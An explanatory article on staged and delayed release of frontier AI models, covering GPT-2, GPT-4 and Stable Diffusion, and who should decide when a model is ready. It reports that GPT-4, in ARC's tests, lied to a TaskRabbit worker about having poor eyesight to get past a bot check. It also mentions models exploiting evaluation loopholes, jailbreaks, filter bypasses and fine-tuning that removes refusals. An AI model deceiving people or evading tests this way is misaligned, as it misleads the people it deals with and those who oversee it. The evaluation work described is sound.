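# Staged and delayed release of frontier AI models, and who should decide when a model is ready

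## What staged release is and how it is supposed to reduce harm

In a staged release, a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, with time between them to learn and respond. In a delayed release, the developer holds back a model it could already offer, to leave time for testing, for protections or for people outside the company to prepare. Both matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI brought staged release to wide attention in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, and developers have since applied versions of it to far more capable systems, up to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Companies have made most of these decisions themselves, but there is now open dispute over whether they should continue to do so or whether governments should decide when a model is ready.

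### Release as a series of decisions about access

To release a model, a developer makes several decisions about who may use it, through what channel, with which functions and from what date. Release covers every decision that gives people outside the developer some access to a model or to one of its parts. The most important part is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, and nobody can recall the copy.

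*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options in six levels, from models that outsiders cannot access to models they can download in full.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the model exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Gain more access over a set period | GPT-2 |
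| Hosted | Use the model through a simple interface while it runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Copy the weights, but not necessarily other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Take everything, including training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

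The lower a level is in the table, the more thoroughly outsiders can examine the model and the less control the developer has over what they do with it. Solaiman lists staged release as a separate level, which is slightly awkward because it describes a movement through the other levels. Whether access is hosted, through an API or by download, the developer can either offer it to the public or gate it, admitting only people it has approved.

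Developers can stage a release in at least four ways, and they combine them. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions from the smallest to the largest over nine months. Staging by user group starts with a few customers and adds more. Staging by features holds back some functions at first. The original API for GPT-3, for example, allowed only queries, and a developer can later add functions such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own examples. The fourth way is to host a model before publishing its weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer first grants access through an API, looks for dangerous abilities, perhaps trains the model further, and publishes the weights only if confident that little systemic risk remains. A technical specialist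 interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested a longer sequence, with research papers and an outline of the architecture first, then hosted use, then the weights.

### Finding faults while the audience is small

Developers limit misuse of a hosted model with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks are universal if they work across a wide range of requests and narrow otherwise. To find jailbreaks and other faults early, developers rely on red-teaming, in which people try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Gipiškis and colleagues estimate that one exercise may take several experts hundreds of hours. Red-teaming can still miss faults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now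 more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

A limited preview adds real use to these tests. The developer first opens the model only to a small group of selected organisations, which it usually calls trusted partners, and watches for faults. When it finds one, it corrects the model on its own servers, which fixes the fault for every user at once, and then admits more people. By then, the fault has reached perhaps a few thousand people instead of millions.

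How much a preview can find depends on its size. Take an illustration with invented numbers. A developer opens a model to 1,000 users for 14 days, which gives 14,000 user-days, a user-day being one person using the model for one day. Suppose that a certain fault appears on average once in 10,000 user-days. The chance that it appears at least once during the preview is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^14,000 ≈ 0.75,

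or about 75%. Now suppose that the fault appears once in a million user-days. The same sum gives about 1.4%, so the preview would almost certainly end without a sign of it. Once 10 million people use the model every day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it beforehand, the developer would need roughly three million user-days: 1,000 users for more than eight years, or some 214,000 users for two weeks.

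The calculation overstates how well previews work, because it assumes that somebody notices the fault and reports it, and that preview users behave like later ones. Vetted organisations have little reason to attack a model, but some of the public will search for jailbreaks and may find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a million days.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can estimate the rare faults without a preview of that size. They estimated how often each query would produce a harmful answer if asked repeatedly, whereas a normal test records only whether an answer was harmful. They then measured how the highest of these rates rose as they added queries, and extrapolated the trend. Using 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in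 86% of their misuse forecasts. This is useful, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a severe harm. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries are of the same kind, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt to what they see.

### Giving defenders time

Some abilities are dangerous even when the model works as intended. A model that finds security flaws in software can help both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it. A staged release can give the maintainers access first, so that they can find flaws in their own code, write repairs and persuade users to install them before the model's developer widens access. Attackers who later obtain the model find fewer flaws to exploit.

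Solaiman argues more broadly that the time between stages is for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. There is no standard length for this period, but Solaiman judges that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

Waiting helps only if defenders use the time to make and install repairs, and if attackers have no equally good model in the meantime. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that if one developer releases a comparable model without restrictions, malicious actors can use that one. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. A month's delay may reduce risk considerably if the company has a long lead, but hardly at all if a rival's model is already out.

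Choosing which defenders get early access is also difficult, because those left out get no head start. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that open weights let defenders inspect and adapt a model, run it on their own machines and depend less on a few closed providers. On that view, withholding weights also limits what defenders can do.

### Keeping the ability to withdraw

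While a model runs only on servers the developer controls, the developer can limit how long a mistake lasts by blocking an account, tightening a filter, returning to an earlier version or switching the model off. Solaiman recounts that Meta took down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. Withdrawal cannot undo harm already done, and a thief with a stolen access key may get past the account checks for a while.

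Publishing the weights removes that limit. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. The developer also loses sight of how people use the model, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats safeguards as a property of the whole system around a model, and someone who downloads the weights need not keep the rest of that system. The downloaded weights still include any refusals trained into them, but according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), fine-tuning can remove these with very little computing power. Tse and colleagues add that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken them. Because national borders do not prevent misuse of open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on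 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a shared international concern.

The image generator Stable Diffusion shows how quickly a staged plan can fail at this point. In August 2022 Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened a first stage in which researchers could apply for the weights. At the time, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Solaiman writes that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began, but other dates suggest that they leaked sooner. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, describes a leak on the message board 4chan before the release. Solaiman's figure is probably the gap between the two official stages, since Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, count 12 days from the announcement on 10 August to the public release on 22 August. By the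 time Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article, which Mind Matters (2022) reprinted in part, 4chan users were making pornographic images of celebrities.

The leak came only days before the company published the weights itself, so it made little difference to the timing. The bigger problem was that the first stage had tested so little. Rando and colleagues found that the developers added the safety filter only three days before the public release. Simple changes of wording got sexual images past it, and it did not check for violence at all. Downloaders could in any case switch it off, and the terms of use were practically unenforceable, as *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recounts. In September 2022 a technique called DreamBooth appeared, which let people adapt such models to a particular face from three to five photographs, and private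 individuals became targets along with celebrities. Stability AI could have responded to DreamBooth if it had only hosted the model, but it had no means of doing so once the weights were public.

Restricting who can download a model is a weak safeguard. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights were on the public internet a week later, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Solaiman calls such restrictions unreliable for downloadable models but grants that they are still some barrier.

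The hardware needed to run a very large model limits who can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally requires at least $200,000 of graphics processors. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is somewhat reassuring, but those actors can also remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy.

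### What staging costs

Delay also postpones the benefits for programmers, patients, scientists and others. For some of them, hosted access is a poor replacement for the model's weights. A hospital may need to keep its data on its own premises, and speakers of a language that no large company is interested in may need to adapt the model themselves.

Access during the wait is unequal, so trusted partners can build products or repair their systems months before their competitors. Solaiman and colleagues doubt that developers can always identify the right people, and warn that choosing them by priority field may exclude unforeseen contributions. A developer that decides who is trusted also gains power over other organisations, which is Solaiman's main worry about the closed end of the gradient. Developers also withhold parts of a model for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot always tell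 these from safety reasons.

The third drawback, less outside scrutiny, weakens the case for staging. A small first stage meant to find faults excludes most of the people who could find them. Some research on how a model works inside requires the weights, and a hosted model can change without notice, making earlier tests impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues could take the Stable Diffusion filter apart because its code was public. They still recommended staged releases as a way to learn a model's limits before the public gets it, but also asked developers to document their safeguards openly. A first stage with few ordinary users and many independent testers with deep access seems the right balance.

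### Advising, delaying and blocking

Somebody has to decide when a model moves from one stage to the next, and disputes about who should decide often fail to distinguish the powers to advise, delay and block. An adviser can examine a model and give an opinion, which the developer may ignore. A body with the power to delay can postpone a release until a date has passed or the developer has met a condition, such as running another test or adding a stronger filter. A body with the power to block can refuse a release altogether, whatever the developer does next.

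By default, the developer holds all of these powers. An older Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), shows how this works inside a company. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, gave feedback on a model's dangerous abilities. The chief executive and a designated officer, who could delay or block the release, then made the final decision and shared it with the board and a separate trust before going ahead.

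Governments can intervene at any of these points. Some rules only require companies to explain why they are going ahead with a deployment, as in a European Commission framework cited by *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators receive test results and be able to delay a release by demanding further tests, safeguards or training. In time, they could also block a risky model by refusing to authorise it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have public bodies, rather than developers, decide who may download or use each class of system.

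In practice, a delay can become a block. If a regulator keeps demanding new tests and sets no deadline for judging the results, it has blocked the release without refusing it.

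## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in four sizes

Until 2019, AI researchers usually put a new model online with the paper describing it, so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI broke with this custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), but published only a version less than a tenth of that size.

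OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line or two, the model could continue for a page in the same style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane nevertheless considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for staged release, because other laboratories were only just becoming able to generate text this coherent.

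### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Staff tried out the model during 2018 with the misinformation around recent US elections in mind. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people had urged him not to release it before that November's midterms. Around the new year, he used it to generate fake stories about Brexit and was startled by how good they had become.

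He also said OpenAI wanted to show that a laboratory could do something other than publish by default, a motive that had little to do with GPT-2 itself. He thought researchers needed to start changing their habits while the precaution still looked like a joke, or they would be unprepared five years later, when such precautions mattered. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. In January, Google researchers had written that their own system might one day generate long, realistic articles, and OpenAI expected Google to publish in the usual way. In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

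### Four sizes in nine months

In the announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but it did not promise any further releases. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position in May, from withholding the model to what it called staged release. OpenAI then published the other versions in order of size, and Synced (2019) reported the last of them on 5 November. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts; OpenAI first listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million.

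| Date | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes; the two larger models, for selected partners only |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
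| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting the model's text |

OpenAI planned to let people study each version and to see how they used it before deciding on the next. For the May release, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others would publish something similar, and what uses it had seen so far. It believed many others could already train an equivalent of the 355-million-parameter version, which it judged riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model.

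A lack of misuse of the 124-million-parameter model is poor evidence that the 1.5-billion-parameter model won't be misused, because a spammer has no reason to adopt a model whose text is too clumsy to be useful. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by letting partners study the full model while the public had only the smaller ones.

Each step was also permanent, because OpenAI was publishing weights. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the term "staged release" has become vaguer since 2019 and now includes releases that can be reversed.

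### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI worked with four research institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a particular subject.

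In the first Cornell results, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had generated the samples and periodically picked some to show readers, to imitate how a disinformation operation would work. Text straight from the model, without that selection, might have done worse. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

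But by November, further Cornell results favored releasing the full model. People rated the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the scores as 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The first rough doubling in size added 0.65 points, and the second added 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish, since the 774-million version was already public.

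Comparing a new model with the last one published is a sound way to estimate marginal risk, but if a developer makes only that comparison, small increases can add up to a large one. The full GPT-2 model scored 0.84 points higher in the survey than the 355-million-parameter version, a difference OpenAI called significant. If OpenAI had gone straight from the 355-million version to the full model, the same survey would have been an argument for caution.

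The other findings did little to support release. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it generated propaganda for each ideology. Detectors were also not accurate enough. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s and did worse on text from fine-tuned models. The detector OpenAI published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text.

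A detector that catches 95% of machine-written text could still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because people wrote most online text in 2019. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, and its detector catches 95% of the machine's posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 95 posts correctly and 495 incorrectly, so only about one flag in six is right. If both error rates were 0.1%, about ten flags in eleven would be right. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed support from human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. It also found that training a detector on larger models' output made it more reliable, and it cited help with detection as a reason for publishing the full weights.

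OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so and no instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI therefore based its decision to publish mainly on the small gain in credibility and the lack of observed misuse. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 protected less than before. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained the decision more simply, saying that the lack of significant misuse gave it the confidence to release the full weights. In August 2019 it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plans, but it did not say how bad either would have to be.

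### The critics, the replications and the laboratories that followed

Many researchers suspected OpenAI of a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay calling for full release, describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Shevlane explains that the suspicion was hard to dispel because a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and university researchers already felt that companies took too much credit. One critic mocked the idea that GPT-2 had become dangerous by beating the previous best score on a standard word-prediction test by 0.8. Another argued that the work was well within mainstream research and asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding it.

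Researchers also objected that they needed the model in order to study its risks. OpenAI's partnerships gave four institutions access but left out nearly everyone else. Shevlane finds that OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of research access when the two conflicted. Opinion was divided, however. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, set out a case for release, but its author declined to say whether OpenAI had decided wrongly.

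The most practical objection was that others would build the same thing. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could, but replied that withholding the model would limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the issue. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. An undergraduate, Connor Leahy, also reproduced it and decided not to publish the result. Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica with 1.5 billion parameters, more than two months before OpenAI released its own model of that size. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying that it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

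Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release a large GPT-2 model it had used in a conversational demonstration. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a similar model for generating news, and at first withheld its larger versions while they studied detection. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. As this case shows, developers treated the size of the largest public model as a limit, so anyone who published a larger one raised the limit for everyone. No agreement bound them, and within nine months of the first announcement the limit had passed the full size of GPT-2.

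### Judging a precaution when no harm follows

Observers saw little misuse of GPT-2. This could mean that the delay prevented harm, that the model was never dangerous, or that people misused it and nobody noticed.

How much a clean record proves depends on how well anyone could look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either five groups ran disinformation campaigns with GPT-2 or none did, and that OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each campaign. If there were five, the chance of noticing none is 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59. Somebody who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should, after a clean record, still put the probability of the five campaigns at

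0.59 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. If OpenAI had an even chance of noticing each one, the same record would bring the probability down to about 3%. OpenAI did not estimate its chances of noticing misuse. Somebody could have measured them by planting known GPT-2 text on a few cooperating websites and counting how much of it the monitors found.

Spammers and propagandists could already write by hand, copy old messages or hire people, so GPT-2 mattered to them only if it saved money or effort. The credibility surveys measured how readers reacted to the text, but not whether the model made it easier to produce. Researchers could have tested this by giving teams the same task with each version of GPT-2 and with none, and comparing how long they took. If the time saved had been negligible, that would have suggested the precaution was unnecessary.

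The strongest test of the delay was whether misuse rose after it ended in November 2019. A clear rise would have shown that the danger was real and that the delay had postponed it. Without a rise, judging the precaution would have required records from email providers and social networks. It had worked if there were many attempts at misuse that failed because of defences built during the nine months, but it had probably been unnecessary if there were hardly any attempts.

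Withholding the full model from August to November 2019 probably prevented very little misuse. Anyone could already use the 774-million-parameter version, which readers found almost as credible, and OpenAI saw no strong evidence that it was being misused. The effect of the earlier delay is much harder to judge, because the public then had only a weak model and few people knew what the full one could do.

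OpenAI may have been right to wait even if the precaution turned out to be unnecessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company came to see its GPT-2 decision as excessive. In 2025 it attributed its caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, would arrive as a sudden breakthrough. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, accused the company of "rewriting history". He replied that the gradual release had already been a way to learn from each model before releasing the next, and that the caution suited what people knew at the time.

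Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 support him. The February and May statements discuss spam, fake news, replication and publication norms, not a sudden breakthrough. Jack Clark, another co-author, was more critical of the forecast itself. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which he compared it to a trader being right about a market's direction but wrong about the timing. By then, Willison notes, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

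Once GPT-2's weights were public, OpenAI could only look for signs of misuse from the outside. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access, partly to pay for its research and partly, OpenAI later recalled, because it could then respond to misuse more easily.

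## GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023: months of testing before launch

Like its predecessor, GPT-3, GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI launched it about seven months after training ended. The main public record of those months is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, trains the first version of its model Claude and does not release it |
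| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opens a preview of a new Bing search engine that runs partly on GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4, and Anthropic launches Claude |

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of its safety work in this period. An early version of the system card gave eight months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The current version gives six, with a footnote saying that some work, such as safety tests on earlier versions of the model, began sooner. OpenAI's product page also gives six months (OpenAI, 2023). The eight-month figure probably covers the whole period from August to March, rounded up, and the six-month figure only the part that OpenAI now counts as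 its main safety effort.

### What the outside testers found

OpenAI worked with more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They tried to get harmful results from GPT-4-early, OpenAI's name for an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and from later versions with safeguards still in development. One of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours testing the model directly, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). At that rate, 50 experts would have spent about 500 hours. The public probably spent more than that on the first day, though the experts knew better than most users where to look.

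Some testers asked GPT-4 and search engines the same questions about weapons. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to a layperson. But many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, and longer ones were more often wrong.

OpenAI reports that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023). He had connected the model to scientific papers and other sources, which may explain the difference. Suggesting a compound is also much easier than making one that works.

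The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. ARC gave the model a way to run code and set it tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In one task, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely replied that it had poor eyesight. ARC nevertheless found the model ineffective overall at copying itself, acquiring money and avoiding shutdown.

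But ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it did not test the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI writes in the system card that a reliable judgment of these abilities would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final version. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting for that test. Months of testing had therefore left one of the most serious questions open, though GPT-4 was probably too weak for this to matter.

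The testers could only advise. The system card notes that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans, and it describes no power for testers to delay or block the launch. OpenAI also concedes that it drew its testers mostly from English-speaking Western countries and from people with higher education or industry experience, so they probably missed risks that other users would have noticed.

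### How OpenAI changed the model, and what it measured

OpenAI removed some sexual material from the training data, but made most of its changes to the model after the main training. It mainly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which workers write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts from best to worst. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings, then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

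These rankings were too coarse to teach GPT-4 exactly when to refuse, so OpenAI also used a copy of the model as a judge. The copy followed a written set of rules to sort each answer into a category, such as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering harmless ones. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, so that GPT-4 would learn the difference.

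To reduce invented facts, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a question, list the unsupported statements in its answer, and rewrite the answer without them. GPT-4 then checked the new answer, repeating the process up to five times. OpenAI used the original and corrected answers as a pair of training examples. It also used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged errors.

The difference between the early and launch versions is plain in the examples OpenAI published. Asked where to buy unlicensed guns, GPT-4-early named websites and the launch version refused. OpenAI chose these examples by hand, so they do not show how often the new safeguards worked. Its measurements compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 instead:

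| What OpenAI measured | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less likely |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often |
| Toxic text in reply to a public set of test prompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |
| Producing factual responses | 40% more likely |

OpenAI carried out these measurements itself. Outsiders could repeat the toxicity test, since its prompts are public, but not the internal evaluations that produced the 82% and 40% figures.

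The 82% is also a relative figure. If GPT-3.5 answered 100 of the forbidden requests in a set, GPT-4 would answer 18 from the same set. If people sent GPT-4 more than about 5.6 times as many such requests (1/0.18), it would give more forbidden answers in total than GPT-3.5 had. Each answer could also be more useful to the person asking, because GPT-4 was more capable.

A comparison with GPT-3.5 also does not measure the effect of the months of testing, because the improvement includes whatever GPT-4 gained from better training in general. To show the effect of testing, OpenAI would have had to publish the same rates for GPT-4-early and the launch version.

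Determined users could still get past the safeguards. On 10 March, four days before release, OpenAI tested the launch version against attacks. It included a working jailbreak in the system card. The jailbreak used the system message, an instruction that developers can set before a conversation begins. OpenAI called this one of the most effective attacks then known and described its safeguards as "brittle in some cases".

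### Opening access in steps

At launch, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use GPT-4, and developers could join a waiting list for the API. OpenAI opened the API to all paying developers in July 2023. It also released features in stages. GPT-4 could interpret images, but at first only one partner had that function, an app for blind people called Be My Eyes. ChatGPT subscribers got it in autumn 2023. The system card covered neither images nor fine-tuning by customers. OpenAI said it would improve the model using the attacks it detected as it widened access.

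OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Readers cannot tell which reason led OpenAI to withhold any particular detail.

GPT-4 had already reached the public by then, because Microsoft (2023) had built it into the new Bing in February. According to Fortune (2023), Bing's chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Microsoft had opened the new Bing to only a limited group, and it soon restricted users to five messages per chat and 50 a day because the chatbot went wrong in long conversations. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching so early.

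Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended this approach, telling Axios, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark critically. Public use of Bing revealed a fault that Microsoft could limit from its own servers within days, which partly supports him. But Microsoft could have found this fault without the public, by having long conversations with the chatbot in a lab.

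### The fear of speeding up rivals

OpenAI also feared that launching GPT-4 would push other developers to move faster, and that safety standards would fall as they raced. In the system card, OpenAI calls this acceleration risk and gives it as one reason for the six months of work.

To estimate the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as a different date or publicity plan, would affect signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI also concluded from its own analysis that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products.

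OpenAI did not wait the further six months, which would have moved the launch to September 2023. The system card does not explain why, or give the size of the effect the forecasters expected. It partly addresses the advice on publicity, noting that OpenAI had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet may not help much when people can easily try new abilities themselves. OpenAI may have thought that rivals were already moving and that more delay would gain little. It also had a commercial interest in launching. Without knowing the size of the predicted effect, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to set the advice aside.

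The recent launches OpenAI had in mind presumably included ChatGPT. In November 2022, while the testers were working on GPT-4, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" without a comparable system card. Customers had already been using GPT-3.5 through the API, so the marginal risk looked small when judged by the model's abilities alone. But ChatGPT let anyone type a question into a web page and get an answer. According to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, the release probably pushed other companies to deploy their own systems. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023.

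OpenAI held back GPT-4 partly to avoid starting a race, but started one anyway by releasing ChatGPT with a weaker model. In its release procedure, OpenAI focused on how capable a model was and overlooked how much an easy, free interface could change. The early launch did help OpenAI make GPT-4 safer and more accurate, using data from ChatGPT.

### Was it a delay?

A release counts as delayed only if the developer could have offered the model earlier, as OpenAI could with GPT-2. Judging whether GPT-4 was delayed requires knowing when OpenAI would have launched the model if it had cared only about selling a working product, and OpenAI has not published that date.

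Much of the wait was arguably a real delay. GPT-4-early already followed instructions. According to the OpenAI technical report, the model did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF as after it, so most of the ability existed by August 2022. From November, OpenAI could also have put GPT-4 into ChatGPT, its hugely popular product. Instead, it consulted experts on nuclear weapons, had the model tested for the ability to copy itself, and sought forecasts about its rivals, which it would not have needed to do if it were interested only in sales.

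The other reading is that OpenAI mostly did what any developer must do before selling a model. Even the expert testers found the model hard to use straight from its main training. RLHF taught it to follow instructions as well as refuse harmful requests, and people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. Customers want fewer invented facts whether or not they care about safety. OpenAI also made the model more capable during these months, as the differences between ARC's version and the final one show.

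Most of the work served both purposes, so the evidence supports the claim that OpenAI did six months of safety work, but not that this work delayed the launch by six months. The expert testing ran alongside the rest. Without it, OpenAI might have launched some weeks or perhaps a few months earlier, but hardly six months. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the date it first had a version fit to sell and the findings that made it wait longer.

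### The test in India and the safety board

Some people may have used GPT-4 while OpenAI was still testing it. Microsoft had access to the model from the summer of 2022. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft dates its procedures to 2021 and says the board reviewed GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, and that he had heard the board had not approved the tests. He said the board then learned of them from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider launch. In the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw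 disputed this and said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models.

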